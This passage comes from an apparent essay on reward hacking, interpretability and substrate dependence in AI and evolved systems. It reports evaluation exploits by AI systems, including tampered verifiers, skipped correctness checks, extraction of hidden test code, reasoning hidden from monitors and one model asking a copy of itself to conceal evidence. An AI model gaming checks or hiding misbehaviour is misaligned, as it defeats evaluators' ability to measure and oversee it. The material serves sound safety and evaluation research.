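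A solution may be legitimate even if explaining it requires knowledge of the implementation. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of logical rules for choosing which of several inputs to pass on, and the set seemed too small to do the job. The experimenters expected to find a scoring bug, but the rules gave the right answer in every possible case. They worked because the software evaluated them in a fixed order, which supplied part of the logic. Here F, M and G agreed, as they did for Thompson's tone circuit on its own chip.

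### Flaws in the program that keeps score

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a file. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring program gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The other candidates got full marks too, and reading their code wouldn't have explained why.

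Lehman and colleagues list this case among their misspecified fitness functions. It fits better under implementation flaws, because the stated rule was to match the target, and a program that deletes the target doesn't match it.

The gaps in mathematical verifiers are less obvious. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the problem set-up, including unreliable answers from cheap language models. They also mention that the verifier checked some conditions only at separate points when they should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at each of those points, but it is negative everywhere else.

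Their first problem went wrong through numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from a limited number of samples. They were looking for a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals, and mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. When the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the integration method gave badly wrong values, and therefore impossibly high scores. The samples presumably missed much of the function's variation.

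Like the triangle problem, this produced a score better than is mathematically possible. A drawing is enough to show why straight lines pass below a bulging curve, but explaining the irregular function requires knowing where the integration routine takes its samples and how it combines them. Errors in arithmetic and errors in scoring can also overlap, as they did here, because the faulty arithmetic was inside the scoring program.

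For some problems, ordinary computer arithmetic can't apply the rule. In geometry, a point either lies exactly on a line or doesn't, but floating-point rounding can give the wrong answer. For a problem that required counting how often points lie on lines, Georgiev and colleagues initially allowed only points on a grid of whole numbers and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. A solution with a small numerical error isn't always an exploit, though. When they searched for ways to pack spheres around a central sphere, they accepted arrangements with tiny overlaps if a mathematical argument could turn them into exact ones.

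Errors in memory management can be more damaging. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU. Import AI (2025) reported that Sakana claimed speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a widely used software library. Outside analysts couldn't confirm these speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

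A kernel was supposed to produce the right answer quickly. Without a working check on the answer, only speed matters, and a kernel that skips the calculation can be very fast. The written task gives no reason to expect a wrong kernel to score well, so the explanation depends on how the evaluation program handled memory. Import AI still considered some of the results impressive, so the flaw doesn't account for everything the system produced.

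Wafer, a start-up that evaluates GPU code written by language models, describes a case closer to substrate exploitation. One kernel requested more of the chip's fast shared memory than it was allowed. Version 6.4 of ROCm, the GPU software Wafer was using, didn't stop this, and the kernel read whatever was stored beyond its limit. Those contents change between runs, but stale data left by earlier work could hide the fault. ROCm 7 rejects such a kernel before it runs. The kernel's behavior can therefore depend on both the software version and what another program left in memory.

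That is a clear dependence on the substrate, but not necessarily exploitation, because a language model may have written a faulty kernel that happened to pass.

Another way to look for reward hacking is to keep some tasks hidden. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this with thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve GPU kernels and algorithms. A drop in the score on the hidden tasks shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the goal or in the code. A kernel that does well only on the visible tasks may have exploited a bug, or it may just suit those tasks.

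### Three answers from one set of test runs

Whether a successful run involved cheating can greatly change what researchers conclude about a model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

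In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
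| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's actions were the same. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, which would make the 11.3-hour figure too low. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three rows, which would make that figure too high. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believed the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

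### When an agent finds the flaw during the task

An evolved circuit's exploit is part of its design, so the finished circuit uses it every time. An AI agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a task, so an exploit it finds during the task exists only in its actions, such as the files it opens and the commands it runs. The agent may use a different exploit, or none, on another attempt at the same task. Unlike evolution, an agent can also read the scoring code and work out what would score well before trying it.

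Evidence that an evolved circuit exploits a flaw comes from the circuit's ancestors. Showing exploitation by an agent means showing that it took an action because it expected a higher score, and the record of a single attempt may be enough for that.

Training can still strengthen a general tendency to look for implementation flaws to exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on o3, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave o3 information showing a conflict between what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. Training seems to have produced a preference for whatever the grader rewards, which could lead the model to exploit flaws that never appeared in training.

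Removing one flaw may therefore not stop reward hacking. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. Rogero recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. So the flaws that an agent with network access can exploit may include security holes in other organisations' computers.

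Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably prevent it. Rogero reproduces a table that METR published in 2025, in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and also 80% with "Please do not cheat" added. It was 70% when the prompt said not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. If each figure comes from about 20 attempts, as the round numbers suggest, differences of this size could be chance, so there is little reason to think the instructions helped much.

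*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also reports explicit reward hacking by two widely used coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. But much of what people call cheating by agents needs no bug. Rogero cites a review by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The tests may have been right to pass those solutions, and the mistake was to treat a pass as proof that the model had solved the problem itself.

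### How far to trust the agent's own account

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Rogero quotes several examples from OpenAI models in training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true." This sentence shows which part of the program the model planned to interfere with and how. Thompson and Layzell needed many measurements and simulations to learn as much about the tone circuit.

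A model's written explanation of an exploit is better evidence of its plan than of why the plan worked. A model might write that a test accepts empty output when in fact the test crashed and the scoring program recorded the crash as a pass. The explanation is mainly useful for showing investigators where to look, and they can check its account of why the exploit worked against the code.

Some exploits may not appear in the reasoning because the model didn't know about them. A model that wrote Wafer's faulty kernel could have believed the code was correct. AlphaEvolve often uses a language model to write a search program, which then tries millions of candidates by itself. If that program finds a weakness in the verifier, the language model's reasoning may contain nothing about that weakness.

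METR (2025) studied models that had access to clues to the answer. When a model needed its written reasoning to make use of a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. Monitors also detected complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning. This makes sense, because a long calculation is hard to do without writing it down, whereas a model might use a simple clue without mentioning it. The result suggests that written reasoning is most informative about deliberate exploits that are complicated, though detecting that a model used a clue is easier than explaining a flaw in a program.

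A model's stated reason can also be a justification for an exploit. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and Thaman suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A reader who accepted those rationales might conclude that nothing was wrong, and the other 28% of episodes included no explicit rationale to examine.

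Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Developers can use a monitor to read the reasoning and penalise the model for mentioning cheating. Rogero reports that this can lead the model to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating, because hiding the cheating avoids the penalty as well as stopping it does. OpenAI refrains from training against the reasoning, which METR counts in its favour.

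METR also found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR argues that if OpenAI's methods could detect this, they would probably detect more serious problems too. This argument is weaker if some kinds of misbehaviour are easier to hide than others. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

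Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested. It may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without saying so. METR saw substantial awareness of the test situation in the model's reasoning, so the absence of such statements elsewhere is only weak evidence that it hadn't recognised a test.

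If a future model produces fewer admissions of cheating, it might be cheating less, or it might have learned to keep the cheating out of its reasoning. METR says ruling out the second possibility requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

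## Why does analysis of the design miss the mechanism?

An analyst can miss the mechanism because the design description omits something the mechanism depends on, or because the analyst's methods don't detect something the description includes. The logic diagram of Thompson's tone circuit, for example, doesn't include whatever changed in the silicon during a pulse. The description of a neural network is usually much more complete. Anyone with the weights and the code can reproduce the network's behaviour closely, and the difficulty is finding the mechanism among millions or billions of numbers.

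### Why designed systems divide into parts

Engineers manage large systems by dividing the work among separate parts. The people who design the rest of a processor, for example, can ignore how its adder works as long as it delivers the right sum on time. This works only if the parts affect one another only through the agreed connections. In a system of 100 parts where any part might affect any other, there are 9,900 possible influences. If each part takes signals from only two others, there are 200, and design rules exist largely to exclude the other 9,700.

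Designers limit how parts interact so that people can understand each part separately. An optimiser's score normally doesn't depend on whether people can understand the result, so the search isn't held to those limits. The system it finds may therefore not divide into parts with separate jobs, or the obvious division may leave out the part that matters.

The premise about designers is true of digital chips but less true of large programs. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) describes climate models that grew as programmers joined many smaller models together with "kludges", local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in the theory. She also describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, found coding errors that the field hadn't known about by running the same calculation with two standard software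 packages. So people can't always understand even a human-made program from its intended structure.

The premise about optimisers applies only to limits the search can break. Thompson's search could break the digital design rules, but training a network can't change the processor's wiring. Training can still spread one function over thousands of neurons, or give one neuron several functions, because neither lowers the score. A trained network may therefore be as hard to divide into parts as an evolved circuit, even though its hardware follows the digital design rules.

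The tone circuit is good evidence for the conclusion's claim that a functional breakdown can omit something essential, but weak evidence for its claim that evolved systems can't be broken down at all. Thompson and Layzell's three-part account of the circuit is a fairly good functional breakdown, but it lacks the effect that measures the length of a pulse. The logic diagram also gave no role to the grey cells, which weren't connected to the rest of the circuit.

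Even the most skilled analyst could not have found the missing effect from the logic diagram alone. The first ancestor that could tell the tones apart had the same logic diagram as its predecessor, which couldn't. An analysis that uses only the diagram must give the same answer for both circuits, so it must be wrong about one of them. More generally, whenever B(D, s) ≠ B(D, s′), no prediction based on D alone can match both behaviours.

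### A processor that engineers fully understand

Analysts can also fail when they have a complete description of the system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation built from this wiring could run video games and record the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

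In one experiment, researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. Each of these 385 helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, which one game needs during start-up and another doesn't. Someone who knew nothing about processors might conclude from the same results that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

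The other methods had similar problems. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples the researchers displayed was directly involved in setting that brightness. A statistical method for finding which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers in use) affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed some influences in the opposite direction. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods recovered the organisation Jonas and Kording already knew, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using modules built from gates, which are built from transistors.

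The simulated chip has no hidden physics, so hidden physics can't explain these failures. The wiring was enough to run the games, so it contained the mechanism even though the methods didn't find it. By contrast, Thompson and Layzell's simulation of the tone circuit never distinguished the tones. Simulating a system from its description is therefore a better test of whether the description is complete than asking an analyst to explain the behaviour, although a simulation may fail just because it is inaccurate.

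The study also weakens some arguments that a learned system has no functional parts. If standard methods can miss the modules that people deliberately designed into a processor, their failure on an evolved circuit or a trained network doesn't show that it has no parts. The test was hard, though, because starting a game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

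### A formal standard for explaining a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside, often with the aim of describing them as simple algorithms. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm faithfully explains a network. The algorithm must match the network's outputs and also predict what happens when a researcher changes the network's internal parts, because very different mechanisms can give the same outputs.

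Geiger and colleagues start with a causal model, which consists of variables and a rule for each that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules. The simplest kind, clamping, replaces a rule with a constant. Let L be a detailed causal model, perhaps with a variable for every neuron, and let H be a simple one with only a few variables. The analyst sorts the variables of L into groups, one for each variable of H, and specifies how to translate the values in each group into a value of the corresponding variable of H. Any variables of L that correspond to nothing in H go into a leftover group, which Geiger and colleagues describe as "forgotten".

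H is then an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i on L that has a counterpart in H,

τ(L under i) = H under ω(i)

τ translates a complete state of the network L into a state of the simple algorithm H, and ω translates an intervention on L into the matching intervention on H. Intervening on L and then translating the resulting state must give the same state as making the matching intervention on H.

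In one example, a network is shown four objects and should answer "yes" if the first two match and so do the last two, or if neither pair matches. A simple algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons agree. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network uses this algorithm and that a certain group of neurons holds the result of the second comparison. The researcher runs the network on square, square, circle, circle, for which the answer is "yes", but replaces the values of those neurons with the values they had on another input, whose second pair didn't match. If the researcher is right, the network's answer will change to "no". If it doesn't change, the researcher was wrong about the neurons or the algorithm.

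This procedure is called an interchange intervention. It has an advantage over setting neurons to arbitrary values, because the network produces each transplanted group of values on some real input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Real explanations are rarely perfect, so a graded score is more useful than a yes-or-no definition.

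### A neighbour that nobody modelled

An explanation can predict every test result correctly and still be wrong every time in use. For example, a circuit might have an input A, an output, and a neighbouring component G that is not connected to either on the diagram. The output is actually A XOR G, which is 1 when exactly one of A and G is 1. If G stays at 0 throughout testing, the auditor concludes that the output equals A.

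| A | G | Actual output | Auditor's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction will be right however often the auditor clamps A to 0 and to 1, but it will always be wrong if G later changes to 1.

Whether "output = A" passes the formal test depends on what the auditor includes in L. If L includes G, the explanation fails. H has no variable for G, so setting G to 1 in L corresponds to changing nothing in H. The outputs should still agree, but they don't. Geiger and colleagues point out that when a model leaves out a variable, their definition requires the rest of the model to be perfectly insensitive to it. But if the auditor never thought of G, L doesn't include it either. L and H then both consist of the rule "output = A", so comparing them can't reveal that both omit G.

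Another weakness of the graded score is that it depends on how often the researcher chooses to include each intervention in the tests. Suppose L does include G, and G is 1 in a proportion p of the tests. The score for "output = A" is then 1 − p. If p is zero, the score is 100% even though L contains everything needed to expose the error.

Running more tests helps only if the tests resemble real use. If G is 1 in 1% of real uses, and the auditor tests 300 cases drawn at random from real use, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will have G = 1 and contradict the explanation. In a laboratory where G is always 0, even a million tests would not contradict it. This is quite likely to happen with a system produced by a search, because auditors may well test it on the equipment it was trained on. If G never changed on that equipment, the search did not penalize relying on G, and the auditor's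 tests there cannot reveal that the system does.

An omitted variable can also hide a real cause. Suppose the auditor tests in a different room, where G is 1 half the time at random. The output is 1 in half the trials whether the auditor sets A to 0 or to 1. Anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that A has no effect on the output, although changing A reverses the output in every case.

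XOR is an extreme example, since G reverses every answer. The tone circuit performed only slightly worse in a new region of the chip, and rounding differences usually leave a language model's next token unchanged. An auditor running only a few tests would be more likely to miss a milder dependence, but a wrong explanation would also do less damage.

### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

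Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help describe what the auditor in this example doesn't know. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, including how its parts work together. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the code ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

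She argues that any of these is possible without the others. Researchers who train a deep network have its code and weights and can trace every neuron's response to an image, but they may still be unable to state the rule by which the network recognises a cat. Conversely, a programmer may know that a function someone else wrote calculates an integral without knowing how it handles unusual input.

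Run transparency is the kind of transparency that matters most when a system depends on its substrate in unintended ways. Creel's main hardware example is a telescope carried by a balloon to measure faint radiation from the early universe. Cosmic rays can flip bits in its electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the algorithm or the code won't reveal this, because both are correct. Investigators need to know what happened in the hardware during the flight.

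MoCo, the image-training method, presents a similar difficulty because its leak depended on which images had shared a GPU. An analyst could have studied the finished weights for a long time without learning this, since the relevant facts were in the training code and the record of the run.

Even full knowledge of one run isn't enough to show that a system depends on some condition, because a dependence appears only as a difference between runs. A complete log of the XOR circuit in the laboratory would contain "G = 0" on every line, but nothing in it would suggest that the value mattered. The log helps only if someone thinks to compare it with a run in which G was 1.

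People also have less reason to look for an exploited property than for a fault. Creel recommends transparency partly because it helps people find "artifacts", meaning behaviour that a system's designers didn't expect or want. Corrupted telescope data gives scientists a reason to investigate, whereas a property that a search has exploited raises the score, so people may mistake its effect for good performance. The scientists in Creel's examples found errors because a result looked wrong or two programs disagreed. Neither has to happen when a system does well on the only machine it has ever used.

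### Does interpretability assume a fixed structure?

Matt Farr and colleagues, whose MoSSAIC project uses the word "substrate" more broadly, argue that problems like these affect mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They say the field assumes both that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's methods to remain relevant and that researchers can use knowledge of that structure to predict whether a system will be safe. They think both assumptions will become less reliable as AI systems change. Applied to the level beneath the computational graph, the objection is that researchers treat the network of mathematical operations as the whole machine and assume that whatever carries them out won't affect their conclusions.

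Geiger and colleagues assume fairly openly that researchers already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, namely its weights, activation functions and internal values. They add that researchers can measure and change these "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike the variables of the weather or an economy. That is true of the numbers in the computational graph, but what a language model writes can also depend on how many requests the GPU is processing together, which the graph doesn't include.

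The mathematics of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption, though. Geiger and colleagues mention a detailed model of computer hardware operating on bits of memory, with assembly code (the basic instructions a processor follows) as a simpler model of the same process. A researcher could therefore include the number format, the batch size or even the temperature in L. The criticism applies to what researchers usually include in L, and they can address it by including more variables, although they can't guarantee that any list is complete.

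Much of Farr and colleagues' evidence concerns changes to a system's design or input rather than to the machine it runs on. They point out that researchers had to adapt their tools for transformers before using them on Mamba, a newer architecture, even though Mamba's calculation is mathematically equivalent to a form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens. They also describe attackers who changed a network's input so that safety monitors no longer recognised its internal activity, while the network continued to produce harmful text. Both are serious problems for anyone who wants to rely on interpretability, but neither requires the same design and input to behave differently on different machines.

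### How LayerNorm hides the effect of removing a part

The MoSSAIC project also uses a result about LayerNorm, a step in which a network rescales its internal values. The result concerns ablation, where researchers disable one component of a network to find out what it contributes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies self-repair, a common problem with this method in which the output changes less than the component's contribution would suggest.

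A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each component adds its output to the stream, including the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. At the end, LayerNorm divides the total by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the overall size of the numbers. The network then converts the result into a score for every possible next token. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's score.

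Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda disable it by replacing its output with what it produced on unrelated text, which normally brings its direct effect close to zero. If nothing else changed, the score of the correct token would fall by 0.5. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the score and the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = Δscore − Δ(direct effect)

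If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Later components may cause some of this by responding differently once the head is gone. LayerNorm can cause it even if every other component keeps the same output. If S is the scaling factor before the head is disabled and S′ is the factor afterwards, then

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

If the original score is 15 and S is 2% larger than S′, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole score, and the head supplied only a small part of that score.

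S usually falls because the components that favour the correct token tend to push the stream in similar directions. Removing one makes the total smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, which they chose because it showed the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest, S fell for about 91% when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero. In this model, no other component acts after the last layer's heads, so any self-repair of those heads must come from LayerNorm.

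They also estimated the size of the effect in several models. For the tokens on which each head mattered most, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on average across many layers. The ratio often took extreme values, so they limited it to between 0% and 100%, and they advise treating the average as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. They also describe LayerNorm as explaining up to about 30% of self-repair, but that is a share of a different quantity.

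Researchers often treat LayerNorm as a technicality, and Rushing and Nanda had expected nearly all self-repair to come from other components. Their result is good evidence that analysts can leave something important out of a description even when it is in plain view. Researchers use ablation to learn what a component does, but here LayerNorm made the ablated components look less important than they were.

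LayerNorm is an operation written in the model's code, and a faithful copy of the network will perform it on any processor, so its role in self-repair is not evidence of a hidden physical effect. Farr and colleagues count it as substrate, but in the narrower sense it belongs to the design D. Researchers can also easily remove LayerNorm's share of the self-repair by holding S at its original value while disabling a head. Thompson and Layzell couldn't do anything similar with the stored charge they suspected in the tone circuit, because they didn't know where it was.

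LayerNorm's compensation for missing heads doesn't look like exploitation either. Rushing and Nanda note that models weren't trained to cope with this kind of interference, so training is unlikely to have favoured LayerNorm for this effect. They first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but later concluded that LayerNorm's contribution was a side effect of the mathematics.

### What digital hardware guarantees

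The best reply to the objection about fixed structure is that engineers build digital hardware to keep the assumption true. Digital design rules stop small differences in voltage, temperature or manufacture from affecting a calculation. An interpretability researcher can reasonably ignore the transistors because chip makers test for this property and customers depend on it.

Researchers can also set limits on some of the differences that remain. When a computer adds n numbers, the total can differ from the exact sum by at most about

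(n − 1) × u × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values)

where u is the largest relative error in a single rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For 4,096 numbers, the limit is about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values, however the GPU groups the additions.

A limit on the error in the scores also limits the effect on behaviour. Suppose a change of batch size never moves a token's score by more than 0.01. The highest score could fall by 0.01 and the second-highest could rise by 0.01, so the choice of token can change only if the gap between them was 0.02 or less. Researchers can count how often such near-ties occur. In a deep network, however, the worst-case error grows from layer to layer, so the guaranteed limit may become too loose to be useful. Researchers then have to measure the differences, and their measurements cover only the conditions they tested.

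The reply is strong for physical effects on ordinary processors. It would be much weaker for analogue chips, which calculate with continuous voltages or currents and don't restore them to 0 or 1 at each step. It also has little bearing on software exploits, since MoCo's network learned its exploit on GPUs that did their arithmetic correctly.

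## How can an auditor detect the dependence?

An auditor can detect a dependence on the substrate by keeping the design fixed, changing one substrate property, and checking whether the behaviour changes by more than it does between ordinary repeats. Before running this substitution test, the auditor needs a list of properties worth changing and a measurement of the variation between repeats. If the test finds a dependence, the auditor still has to trace its cause and work out whether the search exploited it.

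### List what the score could reflect

An auditor should list anything that could have affected the score during the search, including the measuring equipment, since one of Layzell's evolved gates drew its current through an oscilloscope. For a circuit, the list includes the temperature, the supply voltage and the particular piece of silicon. For a language model, it includes the type and number of GPUs, the number format, the driver and library versions, the batch size and the other requests in the batch. For an agent, it also includes the memory and time limits, the network and the scoring program.

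Source code can help an auditor detect the dependence. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) analysed how vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, choose their GPU kernels. For the attention operation in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the batch could affect only three of the software's 26 choices.

An auditor can't tell from the code which choices change the results. Xin and colleagues found two settings of one kernel that disagreed on 31 of 32 token probabilities, while 18 settings of another kernel agreed to the last bit. They could tell these cases apart only by measuring. But one attention kernel had 18,472 possible configurations, and measuring each once would have taken four GPUs almost five days.

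An auditor therefore has to set priorities. It makes sense to start with properties that stayed constant during the search but will vary in use, because the search did not penalize systems for relying on them.

### Look for results that are too good

Some results are suspicious before the auditor substitutes anything. A score may exceed a proven mathematical limit, as AlphaEvolve's did, or a circuit may measure a millisecond with parts that respond in nanoseconds. For a neural network, an auditor can make a similar check by working out what the design could achieve in exact arithmetic, with only the intended information, and comparing that with the actual score.

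An auditor can also remove the information the system is meant to use. Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common labels, and the auditor replaces every image with a blank one. The classifier should then be right about half the time. Over 1,000 trials, the standard error of its score is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be very hard to explain unless the classifier were getting information about the labels from something else, such as the order of the images.

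Checking whether a result exceeds a known limit takes little effort, but a system can exploit unintended properties of its hardware or software without exceeding one. A surprising result may also be legitimate, like Hodjat's small set of rules that gave the right answer in every case.

### The noise floor of a language model

The noise floor is how much results vary when nothing relevant has changed. To find it for a circuit, an auditor repeats the test tones and observes the output for longer than was done during the search. For a language model, the auditor reruns the same prompts, ideally at temperature zero, though the text can vary even then.

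Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

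Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time, because the usual kernels combine results in a fixed order whichever core finishes first. The lab disagrees with a common explanation of the variation, which is that the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give that explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (also titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

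The result changed when the same row of numbers was part of a larger batch. A kernel processing many requests can give each core complete sums to calculate. When there are only a few requests, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. Both methods are correct, but they round differently. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The server would give the same answers if all the requests arrived again in the same batches, but a user who repeats only one of them may get a different answer.

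Changes in batch size don't explain all variation in a model's output. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) distinguish repeat variation, where the same calculation gives different results, from configuration variation, where a change such as a new batch size alters the calculation. On an H100 GPU, they found repeat variation even with a single request at a time. One method gave two different texts in four runs at temperature zero. At step 280, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. The differences disappeared when they turned off one library's attention routine. This repeat variation is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the same calculation always repeats exactly. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues say they would need more evidence to identify the mechanism inside the routine.

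Yuan and colleagues measured how much such effects change test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviations across these configurations for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Number format | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Response length, AIME'24 | Response length, MATH500 |
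| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens | 2,774 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens | 2,090 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 | 139 tokens |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If each answer were a coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be 9.1 points. The BF16 result therefore looks as if each configuration had redrawn many of the answers at random, and it doesn't suggest that the model was adapted to one type of GPU. On MATH500, more than 90% of the BF16 responses diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

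The noise floor depends on what the auditor measures. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy at the three levels was 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01%. The noise floor is high for exact text, much lower for answers, and about 0.3 points for accuracy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) instead measures variation in token probabilities, which can reveal a numerical change even when the chosen token stays the same.

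An auditor who runs only a few repeats may underestimate how much results vary. If results vary randomly, the chance that the next repeat falls outside the range of n earlier ones is about 2/(n + 1), or one in three after five repeats. Repeats taken within an hour may also miss slower changes. Variation also depends on the benchmark, so the one- or two-point variation on a large benchmark may not apply elsewhere. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero.

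### Lowering the noise floor

Averaging over more attempts reduces the variation between configurations. When Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning model choose tokens partly at random and averaged 16 attempts at AIME'24, its BF16 score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 attempts, this fell to 0.4. Calculating in FP32 also reduces the variation, but it doubles the memory and time. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

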